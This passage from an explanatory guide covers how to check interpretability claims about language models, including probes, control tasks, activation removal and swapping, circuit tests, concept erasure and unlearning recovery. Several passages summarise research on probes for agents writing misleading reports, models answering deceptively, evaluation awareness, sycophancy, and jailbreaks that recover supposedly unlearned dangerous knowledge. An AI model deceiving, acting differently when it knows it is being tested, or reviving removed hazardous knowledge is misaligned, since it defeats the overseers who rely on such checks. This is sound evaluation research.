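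The third fault is a label broader than the data behind the readout. GAVEL's rule for election propaganda fires when the model is creating content and the topic is electoral politics, conditions that a neutral guide to voting would also meet. "Deception signature" would be too broad a label for Zhang and colleagues' probes, though it is even more tempting. The researchers took transcripts from agents that had written misleading reports, along with some invented dialogues, replayed them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on that model's activations. An accurate label for the falsification probe would be "GLM-4.7-Flash is processing a report that contradicts the record". The haulage company would need different data to find out whether its own model is lying.

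## Checking that a required representation is present and used

Checking for a required representation takes five steps. The evaluator builds matched inputs that differ only in the property, trains a readout on the model's activations for those inputs, tests it on wording it hasn't seen, compares it with controls, and then intervenes on those activations. The first four steps can show that a readout can recover the information from the activations, but only the intervention tests whether the information affects the output.

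Even a tiny network can represent information that it doesn't use. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for whether an applicant holds a licence and one for the applicant's age, and the next layer uses only the first. A probe can recover the age perfectly, even though the age has no effect on the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple network of this kind to argue that probes can't directly measure what causes a model's behaviour.

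### Matched inputs and new wording

If the two sets of inputs differ in anything besides the property, the probe may learn the other difference. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested this for evaluation awareness. Noël wrapped identical task text in all 36 combinations of six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to announce ordinary use, then computed a direction for each combination by subtracting one set's average activation from the other's.

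Two directions built from different tasks with the same wording were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Two directions built from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37. A team that uses one wording and splits its examples at random into training and test sets will therefore get a reassuring result that is very weak evidence about other wordings.

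Changing the wording could even reverse a conclusion. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between the probe's score and model size was +0.94 with one description of ordinary use and −0.82 with another, while the evaluation wording stayed the same. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine wordings, assuming the models really differ as much as published scores suggest. Even a team checking a single model should report the score for each wording separately, because an average can hide a wording on which the probe fails.

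Noël also trained a classifier on word counts alone, using the 400 items from Manek's study of 11 models. It separated evaluation from deployment items with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to an evaluation, and "write" and "message" to deployment. The classifier had an advantage over Manek's probes because it was trained on labelled items from the same set. But its score means that any direction that tracks prompt format can do well on these items.

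A second control kept Manek's prompt pairs but randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the evaluation. Directions built this way shouldn't mean anything, but in the four models Noël checked, their best-layer scores were 70–116% as far from 0.5 as the published ones. Qwen 2.5 7B's published AUROC of 0.690 was lower than the average for the meaningless directions, which was 0.703 or 0.720 depending on the prompt format. This makes it much more likely that some of Manek's probes were picking up vocabulary or chance patterns. Noël notes that it doesn't show that the models fail to represent evaluation.

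Both controls are easy to run, and a word-count classifier doesn't need the model. If that classifier does as well as the probe on held-out wording, the inputs need revising before the probe's score can be much evidence that the model has the representation.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself, since it has parameters of its own and someone has trained it on the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a task that the language model can't have learned. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept wherever it appeared. "Cat" might always be 12 and "ran" always 37. A probe can only get these right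 by recognising the word and memorising its label. The selectivity of a probe is then:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate on the real labels, at 97.3%, but it also got 92.8% of the random ones right, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points.

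Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because it makes the word easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task isn't much like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe simply memorises each word's label. That seems right, and it means the control only measures one shortcut, memorisation. An evaluator should design the control around whichever shortcut is available. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026)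 used probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat it by an average AUROC of 0.26 in a Qwen model and 0.28 in a Llama model, so they were using more than position.

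Shuffling all the labels is easier but often adds little. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight models technical drawings written out as text and probed for the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent. The probes had F1 scores of 0.68–0.72 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and is averaged here over eight possible answers). Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.12, roughly what guessing would give. Subtracting that from the real scores shows only that the probes beat guessing, which was already clear from the real scores.

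In a more useful control, the probe scored 0.48–0.55 on untrained copies of the same models, with random parameters, so training had raised the score. A second task asked whether a whole drawing had too few, enough or too many constraints. There the probe scored 0.72–0.74 on the trained models and 0.68–0.69 on the untrained ones, so most of what it found was available without training the language model.

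The models did far worse when they had to name the relation between two shapes themselves. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.34, and Mistral-7B gave the same answer 99.8% of the time. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 examples raised their scores to 0.64–0.70. They may have learned to express information they already had, but Liang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may also have changed that information.

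### Removing the information

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BERT, a model that predicts words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left, repeating this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label.

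As a control, the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions. The results for four of their six properties were:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
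| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's internal state hurt word prediction far more than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT used that information. Removing information about where phrases start did not hurt prediction, although a probe could find phrase starts 85% of the time. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt prediction.

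The dependency result looks the most dramatic but is hard to interpret. Removing dependency information meant deleting 738 directions, and deleting 738 random directions was nearly as destructive. Elazar and colleagues also gave each property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. This fully restored word prediction for part of speech but only brought it up to 73.8% for dependency, so the removal had probably also deleted other information.

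The phrase-start result also depends on the task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When it couldn't, as in most of its training, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The effect is small, but it's a reason to say "not used for this task at this layer" rather than "not used".

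Removal may also be incomplete. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) notes that when Elazar and colleagues removed properties from BERT's early layers, later layers could often recover them, probably because BERT also stored them in a form that linear probes miss. Davies and colleagues instead change a property to a different value. *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models* (Rocchetti and Ferrara) gives a simple example. A model fills the gap in "The cat that chased the dog [blank] sleeping" while researchers shift its activation for "cat" from singular to plural. If the model now prefers "are" to "is", it was using grammatical number. This test is more specific than removal because researchers can predict which answer the model should give, not just that it will do worse.

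A model may also use only part of what a probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They broke the probe's direction into SAE features and compared the 100 that mattered most to the probe with the 100 that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Only 12 features were on both lists. Ablating shared features changed up to 27% of answers, while ablating features that mattered only to the probe changed 6% and ablating random features changed 1%.

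When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. They had also chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so we'd expect those to have more effect. Still, the largest parts of a probe's direction aren't necessarily the parts that the model uses. How much control a direction has can also vary by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could often recover a word's broader category from Qwen3 14B, but that the same directions only weakly controlled its word predictions. In two Llama models, the directions did reasonably well at both.

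### Swapping activations between runs

A claim about how a model gets from input to output should imply what will happen if an intermediate step is changed. An interchange intervention tests this by copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the result at a particular location, then adds z. The test goes as follows:

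1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the activation at the chosen location. If the hypothesis is right, this represents 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activation at that location with the saved one.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

If the location held only x, swapping its activation would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 instead of 12. If the network didn't use the location, the output would stay at 6, even if a probe could find x + y there.

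One successful swap could be luck, so researchers repeat the test over many pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of outputs that match the prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this figure to measure how closely a simple algorithm approximates a network. Some pairs would pass even if the network didn't use the location being tested. For example, if the second input were (2, 1, 6), the intermediate sum would still be 3 and the predicted output would still be 6. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs where the prediction differs from the original output.

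Real models rarely keep a variable in one location, so researchers often search for a mapping that isolates it from the rest of the activation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. They also found mappings that gave 100% interchange accuracy on a language task for models with random parameters that couldn't do the task. The assertion should therefore specify the kind of mapping in advance, usually a linear one, and the evaluator should run the same search on an untrained copy of the model.

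### Testing a whole circuit

Some assertions name a circuit, a small set of a model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents three strict statistical tests for such claims.

The equivalence test runs the circuit alone, with substitute values in place of input from the rest of the model. The circuit should outperform the full model on 40 to 60 percent of examples. The independence test runs the model without the circuit. If the circuit performs the whole task, the remainder's performance on an example should be unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test looks for unnecessary connections in the circuit. It adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of removing a connection from one of them. Removing any of the circuit's own connections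 should have a larger effect.

They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Two were synthetic, meaning researchers had built the circuit into the model and so knew the right answer.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction: continue a sequence that appeared earlier | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring: give the next variable name in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
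| Indirect object: work out who received the apple | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than: complete "from 1973 to 19…" with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The synthetic circuits are a positive control, and they passed, which suggests that the tests can identify a real circuit. The induction and docstring circuits come from very small models, while the two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The researchers could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, without making either circuit a worse match for the model.

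Despite these failures, all four non-synthetic circuits did much better than chance when Shi and colleagues compared them with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the full model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. An assertion that these components matter more than random ones would therefore have passed, but not an assertion that they carry out the task.

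A pass also needs careful interpretation, because a circuit passes the strict tests when there isn't enough evidence that it falls short, and testing it on fewer examples makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often bad circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests. They also found that for the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This happened when they replaced the missing activations with ones from a similar sentence, but not when they set them to zero. This odd result is a good reason to specify the replacement method in the assertion.

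### When the right answer is inside but the output is wrong

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) studies cases where a model answers wrongly but a probe can recover the right answer. Each prompt lists eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The model has to answer with the matching action word. The pairs change on every trial, so the model can't answer from facts it learned in training.

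The researchers tested 16 models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. They ran 600 trials on each model, using a third to train a linear probe at each layer, a third to choose the layer and a third to test the probe. They repeated the whole process three times. Two models made too few mistakes to analyse. For the other 14, the probe found the right action on an average of 32% of the trials that the model got wrong. Picking one of the eight listed actions at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

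To check that the probe was reading the pairing rather than, say, the most recent action in the list, they kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question. A probe that ignored the question would be right one time in eight. The probes beat this in 15 of the 16 models, by an average of 37 percentage points.

The probe could often decode the right answer when a model's output was wrong, but it failed on about two thirds of the models' mistakes. It was also trained on a few hundred labelled examples of the task, which the models didn't have. In another version of the task, matched for difficulty, a later instruction replaced one of the pairings, and the probe did little better than chance on the models' mistakes.

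The researchers then used the probe to predict which answers were wrong. Their score is the probe's confidence when the probe agrees with the model's answer, and the negative of that confidence when it disagrees. The score's AUROC was on average 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest-scoring answers. The probe's confidence alone did no better than the model's. The predictive entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, did nearly as well as the new score. The difference of 0.025 could have been chance, and computing entropy doesn't require access to activations.

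For six models, the researchers also froze the probe and tested it on the task with new words, new distracting text or a different amount of distracting text. Across these single changes, the probe's mean advantage over the model's own confidence was 0.100, compared with 0.120 for the same models on the original task. The advantage stayed positive for every model under each change alone, but combining two changes made it negative for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B. These figures compare the probe only with the model's confidence, so entropy might have done as well. They also measure only ranking, so a fixed threshold might not transfer.

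The last experiment tried to repair the mistakes, using a version of the task with six pairs and 256 distracting tokens. When the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers changed the activation h at the end of the question to:

h′ = h + 0.5 × ‖h‖ × d

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, and d is a vector of length 1 pointing from the average activation for the model's answer to the average activation for the probe's answer. The method doesn't use the correct answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. The largest gain was in Pythia-1.4B, from 32% to 75%, and the smallest was under one point, in a model that was already 89% accurate.

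Three controls help explain the result. Pushing the activation towards the probe's answer repaired 10–67% of mistakes, while pushing it equally far in a random direction repaired 2–18%, so the direction mattered. Pushing it towards the correct answer repaired 18–100%, which is the most this method could achieve with a perfect probe. That maximum was only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so a better probe would hardly have helped there. Adding a direction for the correct word just before the output repaired at least 99% of mistakes in every model, which confirmed that the intervention code worked.

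The repair preserved only 64–97% of answers that were already correct, because the probe sometimes disagreed with them. It worked less well in a separate replication with smaller models from outside the Pythia family, repairing at most 19% of mistakes, but the researchers didn't tune the layer and strength for each model there.

The experiment shows that someone can use what the probe finds to change a model's answer. It's weaker evidence about how the models normally choose their answers. The average activation for "sweep" at the end of the question may represent the intention to say "sweep" as well as the word's pairing with a certain noun, so the push may have changed the answer directly, without correcting the pairing.

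### Applying the procedure to the licence assertion

The haulage company's licence assertion only requires a probe score above zero, so a model could pass without using the licence. To test for use, the company's safety team could build the probe from CVs that aren't among the 300 test applications. Each CV would have two otherwise identical versions, one where the applicant holds a heavy-goods licence and one where they don't. The wording should vary, for example "passed the test in 2019" against "failed the test in 2019", and "licence renewed" against "licence revoked". The team would keep some phrasings out of training and report the results for each one. It would also compare the probe with a word-count classifier and with a probe trained on an untrained copy of the model.

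Before intervening, the team should check that the model invites most of the licensed applicants and rejects most of the otherwise identical ones who are still taking lessons. If it invites both groups, it isn't acting on the difference, even if the probe detects that difference.

For the intervention, the team should change only the activation's component along the licence direction, setting it to the average for applicants without a licence. Replacing the whole activation just before the decision would prove very little, because the activation may already contain the decision, and a swap could then turn "invite" into "reject" without involving the licence. The assertion could require at least 240 of 300 invitations for the driving job to become rejections, while a random change of the same size affects no more than 15.

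The test should also include a case where the team predicts that the edit won't change the decision. If the team gives the model the same applications for a warehouse job that doesn't need a licence, the edit should change almost none of the decisions. If the edit makes the model reject those applications too, the direction probably represents something broader, such as whether the applicant seems suitable.

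If the edit doesn't change the hiring decision, the team needs to check whether the edit worked. They can ask the model directly whether the applicant has a licence, and apply the same edit before it answers. If the answer changes from "yes" to "no" but the hiring decision stays the same, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't using this information to decide. The team should also try the edit at earlier tokens and other layers, because the model may be getting the information from somewhere else.

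| Result | What the evaluator can say | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Not decodable | This probe did not find the licence information at layer 20, just before the decision, on these applications. | The information is at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe misses. |
| Decodable but unused | The information is available there, but changing it along this direction did not change the decision. | The model uses another copy of the information, or represents it along a different direction as well. |
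| Decodable and used | Changing this direction changed the decision as predicted on these applications. | Other factors matter more, or the model ignores the licence in applications unlike these. |

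## Checking that a prohibited representation is absent or unused

Suppose a safety team runs a probe for the applicant's sex on a hiring model's activations, and the probe does no better than guessing. By itself, the result shows only that this probe didn't find the information. The activations might still contain it, and the model might still use it.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives an example of probes missing knowledge that a model still has. RMU, a method meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, disturbs the model's activations when a prompt touches on that knowledge. Probes on RMU models don't reach high accuracy, but the knowledge is still in the weights, the parameters learned in training, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) can extract it.

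### What linear erasure leaves behind

Early attempts to remove gender bias from language systems used word embeddings, lists of numbers representing words. Some embeddings encoded gender stereotypes along a single direction, so one fix was to remove that direction. But Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), which Lee and colleagues cite, found that debiasing methods hid systematic gender bias without removing it. For example, "nurse" can score zero on the male–female direction and still lie close to "receptionist" and "housekeeper". A classifier can learn from those neighbours that "nurse" is a stereotypically female word.

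Later methods for concept erasure, which removes one property from a representation while keeping the rest, come with proofs. The method in *LEACE* (2023) rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes whatever correlates with the property, then undoes the rescaling. Afterwards, groups of inputs that differ in the property have exactly the same average activation. *LEACE* proves that when these averages match, no linear probe can predict the property better than a constant guess under the usual ways of penalising errors, and that the method changes the activations as little as possible.

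This guarantee holds on the data used to fit the eraser. As He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out, a linear probe trained on those data will fail by construction, so its failure is no evidence about new data. Even on new data, matching averages can hide a lot. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for jobs, and after erasure one number in the activation takes these values:

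| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 3 (80 people) | 0 (20 people) |
| Drivers | 8 (20 people) | 5 (80 people) |
| Average | 4 | 4 |

A linear probe fitted to all 200 people gives everyone the same score, because women and men both average 4. But among nurses, anyone above 1.5 is a woman, and among drivers, anyone above 6.5 is. A nonlinear probe could learn these cut-offs and identify every woman without being given anyone's occupation.

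He and colleagues found the same problem in image models. They tested 85 pairs of facial attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive. After LEACE, they could still read sensitive attributes from images with the same task label in all four models. They also proved that if sex and occupation are associated, no eraser can make sex linearly unreadable both overall and within each occupation while keeping any linear information about occupation.

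Occupation alone also partly predicts sex. In the example, 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, so guessing "woman" for every nurse gives an AUROC of ½ + ½(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.8. An assertion that allows the model to represent occupation therefore can't reasonably require that nothing in the activations predicts sex. An AUROC above 0.8 would show that the activations contain more information about sex than occupation provides, but a lower one wouldn't rule this out. Testing the probe separately within each occupation is better.

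Linear erasure also leaves a lot of information behind in language models. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, applied LEACE to 13 models and three properties: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A newly trained nonlinear probe was still, on average, about 18 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Their own method repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and edits the activations to make it fail. The best version reduced the average margin to about zero in the 37 of 39 cases where accuracy on a second property fell by at most three points. Gender was the hardest property to remove cleanly because it correlates with profession. But the probe used to test the result was a small network trained for at most 200 steps, so a stronger probe might still detect the properties.

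### Testing what the check would have caught

A claim of absence needs a positive control. One way to make one is to plant the property at a known strength. The team takes activations in which its probe found nothing, shifts all the women's activations by a known amount along one direction, then trains the probe again. If values along that direction follow a bell curve with the same spread for both sexes, a shift of d standard deviations allows an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

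| Planted shift, in standard deviations | Best AUROC from that direction |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 |

With 150 women and 150 men in the test set, a probe that guesses at random would score between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of tests. Even with an ideal probe, the team would often miss a shift of 0.2. A shift of 0.5 should be detectable, but a real probe must first find the direction, so the team needs to run the control rather than rely on the formula. If the probe detects the planted shift of 0.5 but finds nothing in the original activations, the team can say that it found no linear signal of about that size.

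This control tests for only one kind of pattern. The team should also plant patterns like the one in the table of nurses and drivers, run nonlinear probes and separate probes for each occupation, and repeat the search at other layers and tokens. If the claim is about knowledge in the weights, the team should try to recover that knowledge by training the model further.

A claim that the model doesn't use sex needs a different control. The haulage company's test with reference letters shows that editing the sex direction changes pronouns. But the same edit could miss sex's effect on a hiring decision, for example if that effect depends on a different direction. As a closer control, the team could fine-tune a copy of the model so that the applicant's sex decides the outcome in 100 known cases, then remove the representation of sex from the copy and count how many of those decisions change. The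 cases should include some where sex only just tips the decision, because those are the easiest to miss.

### What zero changes in 300 decisions means

Suppose the team removes the representation of sex from the real model and none of its 300 hiring decisions changes. The true rate could still be above zero. If removal would change a share r of all decisions, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

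r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

A common shortcut is to divide three by the number of cases, which gives 3/300, or 1%.

This bound only covers the cases that the method can detect. Suppose it caught 70% of the planted cases. If sex affects a share q of decisions, the method would detect about 0.7q, so:

0.7q ≤ 1%, which means q ≤ 1.4%

For a company that screens 10,000 applicants, the result is compatible with sex affecting as many as 140 decisions.

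The calculation assumes that the 300 applications are independent and representative of those the model will receive. If the team made them by putting ten different names on each of 30 CVs, they might provide little more evidence than 30 independent applications. The bound before adjusting for missed cases would then be closer to 3/30, or 10%.

Whether a model shows bias can also depend on the prompt. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's company description to the prompt and asked for a yes-or-no answer, three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6–9 percentage points in interview rates. Asking the models to reason first removed any measurable gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A team that tested only the reasoning prompt without this limit could have wrongly concluded that race didn't affect the models' decisions.

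The calculation also assumes that real cases are as easy to catch as planted ones, which is probably optimistic because fine-tuning may create a simpler and stronger dependence on sex than ordinary training does. It also treats the 70% detection rate as exact. If that rate comes from catching 70 of 100 planted cases, its lower 95% limit is about 62%, which raises the bound to 1.6%. If it comes from catching 7 of 10, the lower limit is about 39% and the bound is 2.5%. Each of these bounds combines two 95% limits, either of which could be wrong, so it has at least 90% confidence rather than 95%.

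Counting changed decisions is stricter than comparing interview rates for men and women. If the model's use of sex changes ten men from "reject" to "invite" and ten other men from "invite" to "reject", the rates stay the same, but the count is 20. The team should also record how much the log-odds of "invite" over "reject" move, because removing the representation of sex could shift the log-odds for many candidates without changing any of these 300 decisions.

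### The neuron that could mean "doctor" or "male"

An ambiguous readout can also make a model look biased when it isn't. Lee and colleagues give the example of translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the neuron responsible for the masculine *el* could represent either "doctor" or "male".

Suppose a neuron in a translation model represents "male". A tester has 100 sentences about doctors, of whom 90 are men, and 100 about nurses, of whom ten are men. The neuron is active for 90% of the doctors and 10% of the nurses, so as a detector of doctors it has an AUROC of ½ + ½(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.9. The tester labels it the "doctor" neuron. When the tester switches it off, the model stops writing *el*. This shows that the neuron affects the translation, but not what it represents. A neuron that tracked only the person's sex would give the same results, so they don't establish that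 the model chooses the masculine because the person is a doctor.

The tester can find out by using sentences where the two readings predict different things:

| Sentence | If the neuron means "doctor" | If the neuron means "male" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor finished his shift | Active | Active |
| The doctor finished her shift | Active | Inactive |
| The nurse finished his shift | Inactive | Active |
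| The nurse finished her shift | Inactive | Inactive |

Only the two middle sentences, about the male nurse and the female doctor, help test the claim that this neuron infers gender from profession. If the neuron is active for the male nurse and inactive for the female doctor, the tester should drop that claim.

That still wouldn't rule out a problem, because the original sentence doesn't give the doctor's sex. If a "male" neuron is active there, the model is treating the doctor as a man. Lee and colleagues note that this may just reflect the masculine default in Spanish. The tester could compare the original sentence with "The nurse lost a stethoscope" and "The teacher lost a stethoscope". If the neuron is active for all three, the default is a good explanation. If it's active only for the doctor, profession is probably affecting which sex the model assigns.

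The hiring team could make the same mistake. If most of the women in the CVs it used to build its sex direction were nurses, the direction will partly represent occupation. Removing the direction could then change decisions about a driving job because the model has lost information about occupation, which it can legitimately use. Comparing the direction with random ones wouldn't reveal this, so the team should build it from the CVs of men and women with the same jobs.

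### Checking that a model has lost knowledge

Unlearning methods train a model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. A behavioural test checks whether the model can still answer questions about it. Deeb and Roger use a stricter definition of removal, under which the final weights shouldn't depend in any predictable way on what the unlearned fact was. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true date had been 1949, and the model had learned and then unlearned that date instead, its final weights shouldn't be predictably different.

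Nobody can practically check this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger try to recover the knowledge instead:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on 628 of the facts.
4. Test it on the other 157.

If the model can answer questions about the 157 facts after retraining, the information was probably still in its weights, because the retraining didn't include those facts. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, at settings that did little damage to other knowledge. For facts from the model's original training, retraining restored accuracy to at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining.

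The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. Random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right, so if the original model scores 80%, complete removal would give a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%, rather than zero. This helps explain another result, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model on random birthdays and then made it unlearn them. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, which could be close to the rate from guessing. Tests that use newly taught facts may therefore make an unlearning method look better than it would on knowledge learned in the original training.

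Deeb and Roger also ran a positive control. They taught a model random birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to hide some of them while changing only the second half, so they knew the information was still there. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The method could still miss information if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, because learning to reveal some facts might not help with the rest.

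Evaluators can also look for the knowledge directly in the weights. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched two 7-billion-parameter models for weight vectors that each promote words about a single concept. The top words for one vector included "Harry", "wand" and "Ministry". They kept the 285 vectors for which adding noise changed the model's answers about the vector's concept much more than its answers about other concepts.

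The researchers then applied several unlearning methods based on fine-tuning. The models' answers changed a lot, but on average about 196 to 199 of each vector's top 200 tokens stayed the same. In LLaMA 2, one method lowered the average activation of ten such vectors from 2.50 to 2.14, and an automated jailbreak raised it to 3.51. These results suggest that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

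When the researchers destroyed the vector, almost none of its original top words remained. But the model's answers about the concept overlapped with its original ones by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 after one of the fine-tuning methods. Other weights probably held some of the same knowledge. A check of the vector alone would have passed this model too easily.

More recently, Feng, Xu and colleagues showed in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests add substantial new information to the model, which could make it look as if the knowledge had been there all along. Deeb and Roger's use of independent facts is a good defence against this. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal comparison, a model trained from scratch without the deleted data. Harmless fine-tuning shouldn't bring the deleted content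 back in that model, but it tends to in unlearned models. Training such a comparison model would usually be too expensive for large models, so evaluators may have to use made-up facts that they know were not in the comparison model's training data.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports experiments in which erased concepts could return even after fine-tuning on unrelated ones, because the fine-tuning mostly moved the weights back toward their values before the erasure.

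If one method fails to recover knowledge from an unlearned model, that is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong study, removing a direction from the models' activations raised benchmark accuracy for some unlearning methods, while control directions had no significant effect. The study found no confirmed recovery for a method called gradient difference, but Deeb and Roger had already recovered knowledge after that method by retraining. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) proposes a score based on replacing activations during a run, partly to avoid the extra training that other internal tests need. A team could use this score alongside retraining, since each might detect knowledge that the other misses.

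### When "unused" is the better requirement

A team should require the prohibited representation to be absent when other people may be able to read the activations or retrain the model. For example, a hospital might share a model's numerical summaries of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. Anyone who receives the summaries can train a new probe on them. He et al. found that after LEACE, a probe could still detect which patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube. Similarly, if a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can try to recover deleted knowledge by fine-tuning.

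If a hiring model stays on the company's own computers, though, only the model's later layers use the activations, so the company mainly needs to know whether sex affects the decisions. Models may also need to represent sex, and not only to choose pronouns. A translation model has to choose between *el doctor* and *la doctora*, and a model can't check hiring records for sex discrimination if it can't tell which applicants are women.

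Removing the information can also damage the model. Karvonen and Marks aimed to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, without necessarily erasing the concepts. When they set the relevant directions to zero, some models, such as Gemma-3, could no longer give valid answers. Setting them to a neutral midpoint worked better, but it still lowered Gemma-3 12B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.7 points. Mistral Small 24B lost only 0.1 points.

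Even if the model doesn't use its representation of sex, its decisions can disadvantage women. For example, it might reject applicants with career breaks, which are more common among women. The company should compare outcomes for men and women as well as running the internal check. It could also require the model to keep using the right pronouns in reference letters, since a model that had lost the concept of sex would pass the internal check but get pronouns wrong.

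## Checking that a known failure signature does not fire

Some failures are harder to specify in advance than the use of an applicant's sex in hiring, but a developer may have past examples of them, such as transcripts in which a model lied. A failure signature is a pattern in the model's internal state identified from such examples, and the check passes if the pattern doesn't appear. A pass is stronger evidence that the model isn't failing if the pattern reliably accompanied earlier failures and new failures would closely resemble them.

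### Building a signature

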